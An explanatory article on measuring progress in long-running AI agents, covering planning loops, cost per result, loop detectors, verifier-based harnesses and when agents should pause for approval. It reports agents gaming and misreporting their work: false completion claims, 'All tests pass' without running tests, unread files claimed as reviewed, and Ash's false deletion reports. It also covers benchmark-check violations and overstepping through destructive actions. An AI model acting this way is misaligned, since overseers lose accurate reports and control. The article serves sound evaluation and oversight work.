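A produced more output than B but made less progress. A's progress rate reached 0.25 at step 4 and stayed there, while B's rose to 1. A took eight more steps, wrote five times as many tokens and left more than twice as many files, including four extra documents. It wrote 20 times as many tokens as B per checkpoint reached.

Tokens per checkpoint is useful for comparing runs of the same task, but not for comparing different tasks, because some checkpoints take far more work than others. If a run hasn't passed any checkpoints, the ratio is undefined, so the table should show the tokens used and zero checkpoints passed.

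The number of steps since the last progress is the most useful figure while a run is still going. On its own it can't establish that A is in a planning loop, because an agent could also spend 16 steps on a difficult diagnosis. But it gives a reviewer reason to read the log from step 5 and check whether each plan changed what the agent did next. A sensible limit, whether applied by a reviewer or an automatic loop detector, depends on the task, and the gaps in earlier successful runs are a good guide. B never went more than four steps without passing a checkpoint. On tasks like those in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, a limit based on short bug fixes would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

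### Cost per result

Looking only at the successful run would also understate what the fix cost. Someone who started both agents spent 36,000 tokens to get one working fix, not 6,000. The cost per result is

*cost per result* = (cost of all runs, including failures) / (number of tasks completed).

Failed attempts can make up most of the cost per solved task. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of 101 dollars on each task it solved and 664 dollars on each task it didn't. Including the failures, its cost per solved task was 838 dollars, about eight times the average for its successful runs. hy4 solved fewer than half as many tasks, but its cost per solved task was 19 dollars. Depending on the model, between 83% and 99% of the money went to tasks it never solved.

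The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending across all models but only 21% of the solutions. Late steps cost more, even if the agent writes very little, because each step resends the whole history. The spending estimates use list prices, without the discount many providers give for text the model has already processed, so they overstate how much more late steps cost.

The cost of running an agent should include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, each multiplied by its price. Status reports added to the agent's history incur a charge again at each later step until compaction removes them, and counting only the tokens the agent writes would miss this cost.

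### Why the agent's report can't be the measure

Agent A could truthfully end its run with "I've reproduced the bug, analysed the tax code and prepared a three-stage plan for the fix." Agent B wrote one word. If evaluators judged progress by the agents' own accounts, A would look at least as good as B, and it could raise its score by writing a longer message.

Even an honest report leaves out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with their logs. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls and involve 15 model versions, mostly in Claude Code. The researchers measured

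*omission* = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions / all logged actions).

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, average omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model reconstructing the types of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect.

High omission isn't necessarily a fault. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, a four-claim report could cover at most 7% of a 59-action log, and most readers wouldn't want a final message that listed every action. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it is a poor warning sign of bad work.

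Reports also seemed to drift towards the plan when the agent departed from it. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated what share of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in the plan and what share appeared in the log, and subtracted the log's share from the plan's.

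Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits the code but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests. The plan contains both reported actions in order, for a score of 1, and the log contains only one of them, for a score of 0.5. The difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive difference means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

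In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median difference was zero, so reports weren't generally biased toward the plan. But the difference grew as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

Part of that correlation follows from how the measures work. A report can match the plan better than it matches the log only if the agent departed from the plan, because when an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step. The drift may still be real, particularly in the sessions that departed furthest, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

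The study can't show how often the reports were false. A model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%, little better than chance. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the overall result that 35.3% of claims lacked support. In one claim that the human coder rejected, the agent had reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them.

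In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) have since checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand for false and unsupported claims. One researcher compared the reports with the records of the work, and another checked the results. They found at least one such claim in 37.2% of the reports.

An agent can do real work and still make a false claim about the result. In one session, an agent trying to repair a database added code to create the missing tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The new code discarded every command it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment, so the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Counting edits or reading the report would have suggested progress, but starting the server and checking for the tables would have shown that they were still missing.

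In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader could learn the state of a task from the agent's reports. They had agents work on 37 real software bugs and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A model that saw only the reports scored 52.0%, compared with 92.7% for the same model with the full record. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug, the gap was still 34.8 points at the end.

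The agents could usually supply the missing information, scoring 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions directly. But a supervisor has to know what to ask. In one run, the agent had noticed that a password change could cause a server error on a user's other devices, but its reports didn't make this clear. Two people examined a sample of the missing information and judged that, for more than half of it, the report mentioned the right event without enough detail to be useful.

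A model wrote the questions, and they may favour technical details that a supervisor doesn't need. But the gap was about as large for questions that two other rounds of model labelling had marked as relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Rewriting the reports from the full record, at about the same total length, raised the score by roughly eight points. Better reports are therefore possible, though the rewritten ones still left out a lot.

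The contradictions are easiest to see outside coding. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email, chat and control of their own computers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, describe several cases in which an agent reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. These three involve Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5:

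- A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup and then claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.
- Another request was to keep a timestamp in a file and check whether it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete".
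- A researcher objected to Ash naming him in a public post. Ash removed names from its memory files and assured him that "the record is gone", but the whole conversation was still in its current history.

Checking the mailbox, the running programs and the history would have revealed the problems. The second message was technically true, since the scripts did start, but it omitted that they had no way to stop. These cases show that such reports occur but not how often, and the researchers were deliberately putting the agents under pressure.

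Agents' final reports are still useful, because an agent's admission that it hasn't finished seems more reliable than its claim that it has. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest checking claims of success first.

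Frequent claims of success are a poor signal of progress too. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 92% of the agents' completion claims came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra first claimed to be done after a median of seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 claims on the tasks it didn't solve. The harness sent agents back to work after each failed check and stopped only when a claim passed, so a single failing run could add dozens of claims to the total. The 92% is therefore not the chance that a given run will fail after claiming success.

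### When the agent gains knowledge instead of changing files

Checkpoints work best when the task changes something that a program can inspect. Research and debugging often produce knowledge instead, so the checkpoint has to test that knowledge.

An agent that claims to have found the cause of a crash should be able to name a condition that triggers it, and a program can test that condition. If the agent says an update caused the crash, removing the update should stop it. Ruling out a cause counts as progress when the log contains a result that the cause can't explain.

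Sometimes the log shows directly whether the agent did the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. The 12 models included Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

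In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files would have fitted in its context window. In 52.8% of these runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Counting opened files is only a minimum check, since an agent can open a file and learn nothing. Planted defects are a better test because the agent has to notice them. Someone who uses an agent for reviews can hide a few known errors in the material and check how many the agent reports.

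### Checkpoints that measure the wrong thing

A checkpoint can be too coarse to show whether the agent did what the user wanted. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a test that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. The benchmark's developers look for such gaps by having people and several strong agents attempt each task. They also look for tests that reject correct answers over harmless formatting differences.

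The benchmark averages about 27 checkpoints per task and scores the final state against all of them in any order, so an agent can take an unexpected route to the goal. With so many checkpoints, an agent can earn a lot of credit without finishing a task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, agents almost never finished, even though their partial scores stayed high. A rising partial score is evidence that an agent is doing something, but a score of about 50% doesn't mean it has delivered half the value, since an expense claim with 20 correct fields is worth nothing until someone can submit it.

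An agent's score also depends on how its test results are averaged. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which agents gather and organize information from the web, divides each checkpoint into smaller tests and reports several scores. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with a single test and another with four, and the agent passes the single test and three of the four. Its score is 80% if all five tests count equally, but 87.5% if the two checkpoints count equally.

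| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every test must pass | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints passed completely | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Share of all tests passed | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Average share passed within each checkpoint | (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 |

All four numbers describe the same work, so progress scores from different evaluations are comparable only if the evaluations use the same rule. Someone tracking one agent should choose a rule before the run and keep it.

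Note-taking can also affect measurements of progress. Some evaluations score a project each time the agent saves a version, even if the agent changed only its notes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluates agents on AI research, removes these notes-only versions before calculating progress. It keeps any version in which the agent changed a file that matters to the task, along with unclear cases and failed attempts, so that the filtering doesn't hide real setbacks.

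Agents can also pass an outcome check without doing the intended work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that evaluators have to keep inspecting and repairing their checks as models change. On one coding benchmark, confirmed violations affected 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Reading the logs of a few successful runs is a reasonable precaution for an ordinary task, and it matters more if anyone uses the score as a training reward.

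### Tasks without a checkable end

No program can test whether an agent has reduced global poverty or written a wise strategy. There is usually something smaller to check, such as whether a charity replied or whether a reader can find the answer to a question in the report. These checks can show that an agent is stuck, but passing them doesn't show that it has achieved the larger goal, since every reply from a charity could be a rejection.

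Before the agent starts a research report, the person who requested it can list the questions it has to answer. A checkpoint passes when the draft answers one of these questions and the cited source supports the answer. If the research turns up a better question, the list may need to change. The reviewer should then rescore earlier drafts against the new list so that the change itself doesn't count as progress.

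Some qualities still need judgment. OSWorld 2.0 uses model judges for about 12% of its total score. It has them answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade, and tests each judge on both correct and nearly correct examples before using it. A person can follow the same method, preferably before reading the agent's status reports.

If nobody can name a result that would count as progress, running the agent longer can't show whether it is stuck. The practical choice is to set a budget, review what the agent has produced when the budget runs out, and decide whether the results justify spending that much again.

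## Getting a stuck agent to act

The easiest way to get a stalled agent moving is to reword the request, followed by changing the harness and then retraining the model. Harness changes range from adjusting one setting to weeks of engineering. It makes sense to try these options roughly in that order, after ruling out a missing permission or a broken tool.

### Asking for the result

Sometimes an agent stops at a proposal because the user asked for one. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to current Claude models, a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" gets only suggestions, while one who writes "Change this function to improve its performance" gets an edit.

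In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) recommends giving the agent the whole task at once, with a description of what "done" looks like and when to stop and ask. For the payment migration, the request might be: "Move the shop to the new payment library. You're done when a test purchase and a test refund both go through. Ask me before changing the live database." The second sentence can also serve as a checkpoint.

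### Instructions against stopping at a plan

Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. In its sample prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tells the model to "never end the interaction with only a plan" unless the user asked for one. OpenAI also tells it to end each run with an edit, or with a specific obstacle and a question about it, and to skip the planning tool on roughly the easiest quarter of tasks. If the model keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without clear progress, it should stop and ask whatever it needs to know.

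OpenAI's newer guidance, from December 2026 for GPT-6.2, addresses agents that ask before doing what the user already requested, as well as agents that only plan. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait, so the suggested prompt also rules out ending on an offer, a request for a routine decision or instructions for the user to carry out. If the model has authorization, it should take the step itself and say what it assumed.

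Anthropic's closest equivalent is in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. On long unattended tasks, this model sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks "Shall I apply this?" about something the request already covered. Anthropic suggests two additions to the system prompt:

- One tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Before ending its turn, the model should check its last paragraph, and if that is a plan, a question or a promise, do the work now.
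- The other makes the user's request the scope of the work. If one part is blocked, the model should finish the others and report what it left out.

Anthropic finds that the first addition produces most of the effect, much of it through the opening sentence about the user not watching. But the same text can make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request. It also needs an exception for when users are only describing a problem and should get an assessment, not a fix. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, for the model released in November 2026, still lists turns that end before the work is done.

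These guides show that the companies have seen the behaviour in their newest models, but not how often it occurs. The guides don't give success rates with and without the suggested text, so operators have to make that comparison on their own tasks.

Instructions are easy to add, but they go out of date. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some old instructions also do harm. Anthropic warns that telling Claude Opus 5 to verify its work makes it check too much, because it already verifies its work without being told. Requests for an upfront plan are worth removing first, since they can end a run before the work starts.

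The remedy for a model that deliberates too long depends on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests an instruction to choose one approach and reconsider it only if new information contradicts it. Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort and above even when told to answer without deliberating, so Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting. That may not help with a planning loop, since Cuadron and colleagues found that o1 overthought slightly more at low effort.

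### Budgets and checks at the end of a run

The simplest change to the harness is a step budget, which limits how long a stuck run can last. It doesn't make the agent act, though, and a tight budget also stops slow runs that would have succeeded. Alerting someone earlier, without stopping the run, wastes less. For example, the harness could send an alert if the payment agent hasn't edited a file by step 30.

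The harness can keep an agent from stopping too soon by testing its work before letting it stop. Anthropic describes several ways to do this in Claude Code. A user can set a goal, which a separate evaluator checks after every turn, or write a script called a Stop hook, which prevents the turn from ending until a check passes. If the script makes a test purchase, for example, the agent can't pass the check by writing another plan. Claude Code lets the turn end after the hook has blocked the agent eight times in a row.

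Someone has to write the check, and each rejected attempt uses tokens. The check also can't give the agent an ability it lacks, and a blocked agent may claim to be finished again, as many did on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### How loop detectors work

A loop detector watches the log for signs that a run is stuck. The most common kind looks for repeated tool calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* gives exact rules for one. In that harness, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, used the following procedure:

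1. After each tool call, the harness compares the tool's name and inputs with those of the previous call.
2. If both match exactly, the streak grows by one. Any difference ends the streak, even a request for the next page of the same file.
3. At five identical calls, the harness adds a single reminder to try something else.
4. At eight identical calls that all fail, it ends the run. It doesn't count a refused permission as a failure.

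Under these rules, GLM-5.2 would have received one reminder while it ran the same successful query 254 times at Funnel. The harness would never have ended the run for repetition, because the query didn't fail.

OpenHands, the open-source harness that Cuadron and colleagues used, now looks for five patterns and can stop the run when it finds one. Four of them are the same action producing the same result four times, the same action producing an error three times, two actions alternating for six cycles, and repeated context window errors. The fifth, which OpenHands calls a monologue, is three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or meaningful progress. Only the monologue check is aimed directly at an agent that talks instead of acting.

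The monologue rule covers only messages, so it misses plans that the agent writes with a planning tool or saves to a file. OpenHands also examines only what happened after the user's last message, so a person who types "continue" after every plan restarts the count. The rule can't trigger in a harness that ends the run at the first message without a tool call, because the agent never sends three in a row.

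Other detectors compare the text of different steps. Cao and colleagues' lexical and semantic scores, described earlier as part of a training penalty, could also flag a stuck agent during a live run. A harness can instead check whether the screen has stopped changing. zeptoclaw, a small open-source assistant, stores fingerprints of recent screens and treats three unchanged screens in a row as a warning sign.

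Suppose the payment agent alternates between reading `checkout.py` and calling `update_plan`, and each call only rewords the same plan. The first version is "Update the checkout, update refunds, run the tests." The next is "Phase A: migrate purchases. Phase B: migrate returns. Phase C: verify."

| Detector | Does it catch the reworded plans? | What it may flag by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls in a row | No, because each new plan ends the streak | Repeated checks on a slow process |
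| Two alternating actions | No, because the plans aren't identical | Editing and testing in turn |
| Consecutive messages | No, because the plans are tool calls | A series of requested updates |
| Similar wording | Probably not, because few words match | Reports that follow a template |
| Similar meaning | Probably | A plan with one important correction |
| Unchanged task state | Yes, if it ignores plans and notes | A long diagnosis |

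An unchanged-state detector is the best fit for planning loops, provided it monitors the shop's code and checkpoints. If it monitors the whole disk or screen, it will count every new version of the plan as a change. Someone should still read the log before stopping the run.

### What to do when the detector fires

The harness can respond in stages as an agent keeps repeating a call. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, lets them set a separate threshold for each response, ranging from recording the streak to blocking the repeated call to stopping the run. One option, "escalate", runs the next turn on a stronger model and then switches back to the cheaper one. OpenRouter warns that if a developer sets up blocking without stopping, a model can keep retrying the blocked call. The documentation excerpted here gives no success rates, but a single turn on a stronger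 model costs little to test.

A reminder works best if it names a specific action. The payment agent could easily respond to "You're not making progress" by writing a better plan, but it would be harder to respond that way to "replace the checkout call now, then run the purchase test."

Where reminders go also matters. If a harness using GPT-6.2 edits earlier parts of the history, OpenAI's software drops the model's saved reasoning, and the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work. With Claude Fable 5.1, inserting and later removing reminders can also invalidate earlier reasoning, so Anthropic recommends leaving the history unchanged and adding each reminder at the end. A loop detector that edits the history could therefore cause some repetition itself.

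### Starting again with a clean history

If reminders don't work, the operator can start a new session with an empty context window but the same files. This removes the pile of old plans, which may itself encourage the model to write more. Anthropic considers its latest models extremely good at working out the state of a project from its files, and sometimes prefers a fresh start to compaction. It recommends telling the new session exactly how to begin:

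- Read the progress notes, the list of tests and the record of past changes to the code.
- Run a basic test of the whole system before building anything new.

Anthropic was already recommending fresh starts in October 2025, but it hasn't published a comparison with other ways of rescuing a stuck agent. After a restart, the agent has to use tokens to read everything again, and it loses whatever it learned but didn't save. For the payment agent, the handoff should include verified facts ("the new library has no partial refund function") and leave out the previous plans. Otherwise the agent may just keep revising them in the new session.

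### Planning tools and compaction

Fan and colleagues tested whether built-in planning and compaction help. They ran Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks. The planning tool kept a to-do list that the harness showed the model before every turn. Except on trivial tasks, the model had to write a plan before doing anything else.

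These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, first without the planning tool and then with it:

| Model | Bugs fixed | Cost per task | Runs that ended without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 68.6% → 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 15.6% → 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 1.4% → 2.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 2.0% → 1.2% |

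The planning tool got the smallest model to act. Without it, half of that model's runs ended within five turns, mostly before it had found the relevant code. The two strongest models edited something in nearly every run even without the tool. The tool cut their costs by about 30%, mainly because they did less checking after the edit. Only the smallest model's change in success was statistically significant.

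The worrying case is Nemotron-3 120B, which ended more runs without an edit when it had the planning tool. In most of the additional runs, it never got past looking for the right code. These statistics could reflect a planning loop, but they could equally reflect an agent that gave up or stopped after announcing its next step. So it is worth testing each model with and without a planning tool.

Compaction helped most when the context window was small. With a 32,000-token window, the four methods that shortened the history raised the share of bugs fixed by an average of 36 percentage points over a harness that let the window overflow. With a 128,000-token window, the gain was under 3 points. Compaction let the agents work for longer, but they went through the same phases in much the same proportions. It therefore helps runs that would otherwise run out of context, and there's little reason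 to expect it to help an agent that has plenty of context left and keeps planning.

The cheapest method replaced bulky old tool results with short placeholders and summarized the history only if that wasn't enough. Giving agents a tool to recover the removed results didn't raise accuracy, and in more than half of the settings no agent used it.

Fan and colleagues left the loop detector on in all 176 settings, so the study can't show whether the detector's reminders helped. They also ran each task only once per setting, tested only one planning tool design, and turned the tool off only with the largest context window. They didn't include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in the comparison.

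### Recording progress only after a check

A more thorough change is to stop the agent from deciding what counts as progress. A basic way to do this is to keep a list of features or tests, each with a status. Anthropic recommends having the model write the tests before it starts and keep their results in a structured file, and firmly instructing it not to remove or edit tests. Free-form notes go in a separate file.

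*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes using a feature list to build a web app over many sessions. The first session listed more than 200 features and marked them all as failing. Later sessions worked on one feature at a time and changed its mark only after testing it. This addressed two problems Anthropic had seen. Some agents tried to build everything at once, and others saw some finished work and declared the whole project complete. Writing a new plan doesn't change any marks on the list. But the agent updates the list itself, so the marks are self-reports unless a separate program runs the tests.

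Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, take that power away from the agent. Their system, for agents that operate desktop software, divides the work between three roles:

1. A planner reads the current requirements and picks the next subgoal.
2. An actor attempts it by clicking, typing or running commands.
3. A verifier looks for evidence, such as a file on disk, a web address or the contents of a spreadsheet cell.

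Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only the verifier can change its status. Rewriting the plan therefore doesn't advance any requirement. If none advances, the system can replan, retry, repair the environment or hand the task to a person.

In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 academic conferences. It claimed to be done when it had filled in 8. The system rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

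On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, StructAgent raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 31.6% to 62.2% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 27.0% to 46.9%. The stronger MiniMax-M3 gained less, from 75.2% to 78.9%. The verified-progress rule probably doesn't explain all of these gains. Agent S3, a rival framework without the rule, reached 60.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, so most of that model's gain came from having a good framework of some kind.

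The verifier also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues compared its final decisions with the benchmark's own checks on 354 runs. Their figures imply that more than a quarter of the runs it accepted as complete weren't. In an audit of 83 failed runs, verifier errors were the main cause of 30% of the failures, about the same share as planner errors or actor errors. The approach works best where success can be checked in a file or a setting, and it requires extra model calls and engineering work. For a one-off bug fix, a Stop hook with one good test gives much of the benefit.

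### Training agents to interact more

Operators of closed models can't change the training, but developers can, and so can operators of open models. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent can use additional computing power to reason longer before each action or to take more actions and learn from the results. A web agent can't find out what is on an unopened page by reasoning longer.

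"Thinking vs. Doing" first tested longer interaction without training. Prompting the agent to check again when it was about to finish gave it more chances to explore and improved its success on web tasks. The paper then trained Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning, starting with short runs and gradually allowing longer ones. The resulting agent was the best of its time among web agents with open models and data, and it learned to vary how much it explored.

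This supports teaching agents to look things up instead of speculating. However, Shen and colleagues measured success on web tasks, not the number of useless plans, so they didn't directly test a cure for planning loops. More interaction can also lead to a different loop, in which an agent opens page after page. Cao and colleagues' penalty on repetition addresses that problem, but their version needs runs from a stronger teacher model. Both methods require computing power, suitable tasks and a way to check results, so they make sense mainly for someone who runs the same kind of task many times.

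### When the agent should wait

The main objection to pushing an agent to act is that it may act badly. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for planning loops in current models. The models in *AgentAbstain* were much better at acting than at holding back, and the agent in Giskard's account deleted a live database's storage when it should have asked. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or extends features that nobody mentioned. Telling the model to leave such things alone substantially reduced these additions, with no measurable change in task success.

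Telling an agent to act more on everything is therefore a bad idea. Whether it should ask depends on the action, and asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the person would stop or correct the action, *L* is the loss this would prevent and *D* is the cost of waiting. Suppose waiting costs the payment migration 5 dollars. If an edit to the checkout code has a 10% chance of being wrong and would cost 2 dollars to undo, asking prevents an expected loss of 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. If deleting the old payment records has only a 1% chance of being wrong but would cost 50,000 dollars, asking prevents an expected loss of 500 dollars, and the agent should wait.

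OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance mostly fits this rule. Both want the agent to continue with reversible work that the request covers, and to stop before destructive steps or a real change of scope. For the payment agent, that would mean:

| Go ahead | Wait for a person |
|---|---|
| Read the code and settings | Delete files, branches or database tables |
| Edit files in its own copy of the project | Overwrite shared code or its history |
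| Run tests and make test purchases | Change the live shop or other shared systems |
| Draft a message to customers | Send the message |
| Prepare a refund request | Release the money |
| Choose between two equivalent designs | Drop a feature the user asked for |

The two companies differ slightly on which actions need confirmation. OpenAI's prompt lets the agent create a draft pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can see, while Anthropic lists pushing code among the actions that warrant confirmation. The project's owner has to decide cases like this in advance. OpenAI also tells GPT-5.3-Codex to stop immediately if it notices unexpected changes that it didn't make, since they may be someone else's work.

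An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. With GPT-6.2, developers can add a tool that sends the user a question while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Anthropic tells its model to finish everything else first and put the question at the end. The payment agent can ask whether to keep the old records, then migrate the checkout code while it waits. This lowers *D*, so the agent can ask more often.

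Prompts alone are too weak to protect anything valuable. Anthropic says its recommended prompt text on payments guides the model but doesn't enforce anything, and advises having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. If an agent should never pay anyone, the safest arrangement is to give it a tool that queues payment requests and no tool that sends payments.

A safety rule can also leave an agent stuck. Anthropic's payment text forbids the model from sending a payment even after a person has approved it. If the agent's only payment tool shows each request to a person for approval, nobody can see the request until the agent calls the tool, which the rule forbids. The agent may then describe the payment and wait for an approval that nobody knows to give. Anthropic's solution is either to add a separate tool for requesting payments, or to remove the two sentences that forbid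 payments and have a person approve each payment call.
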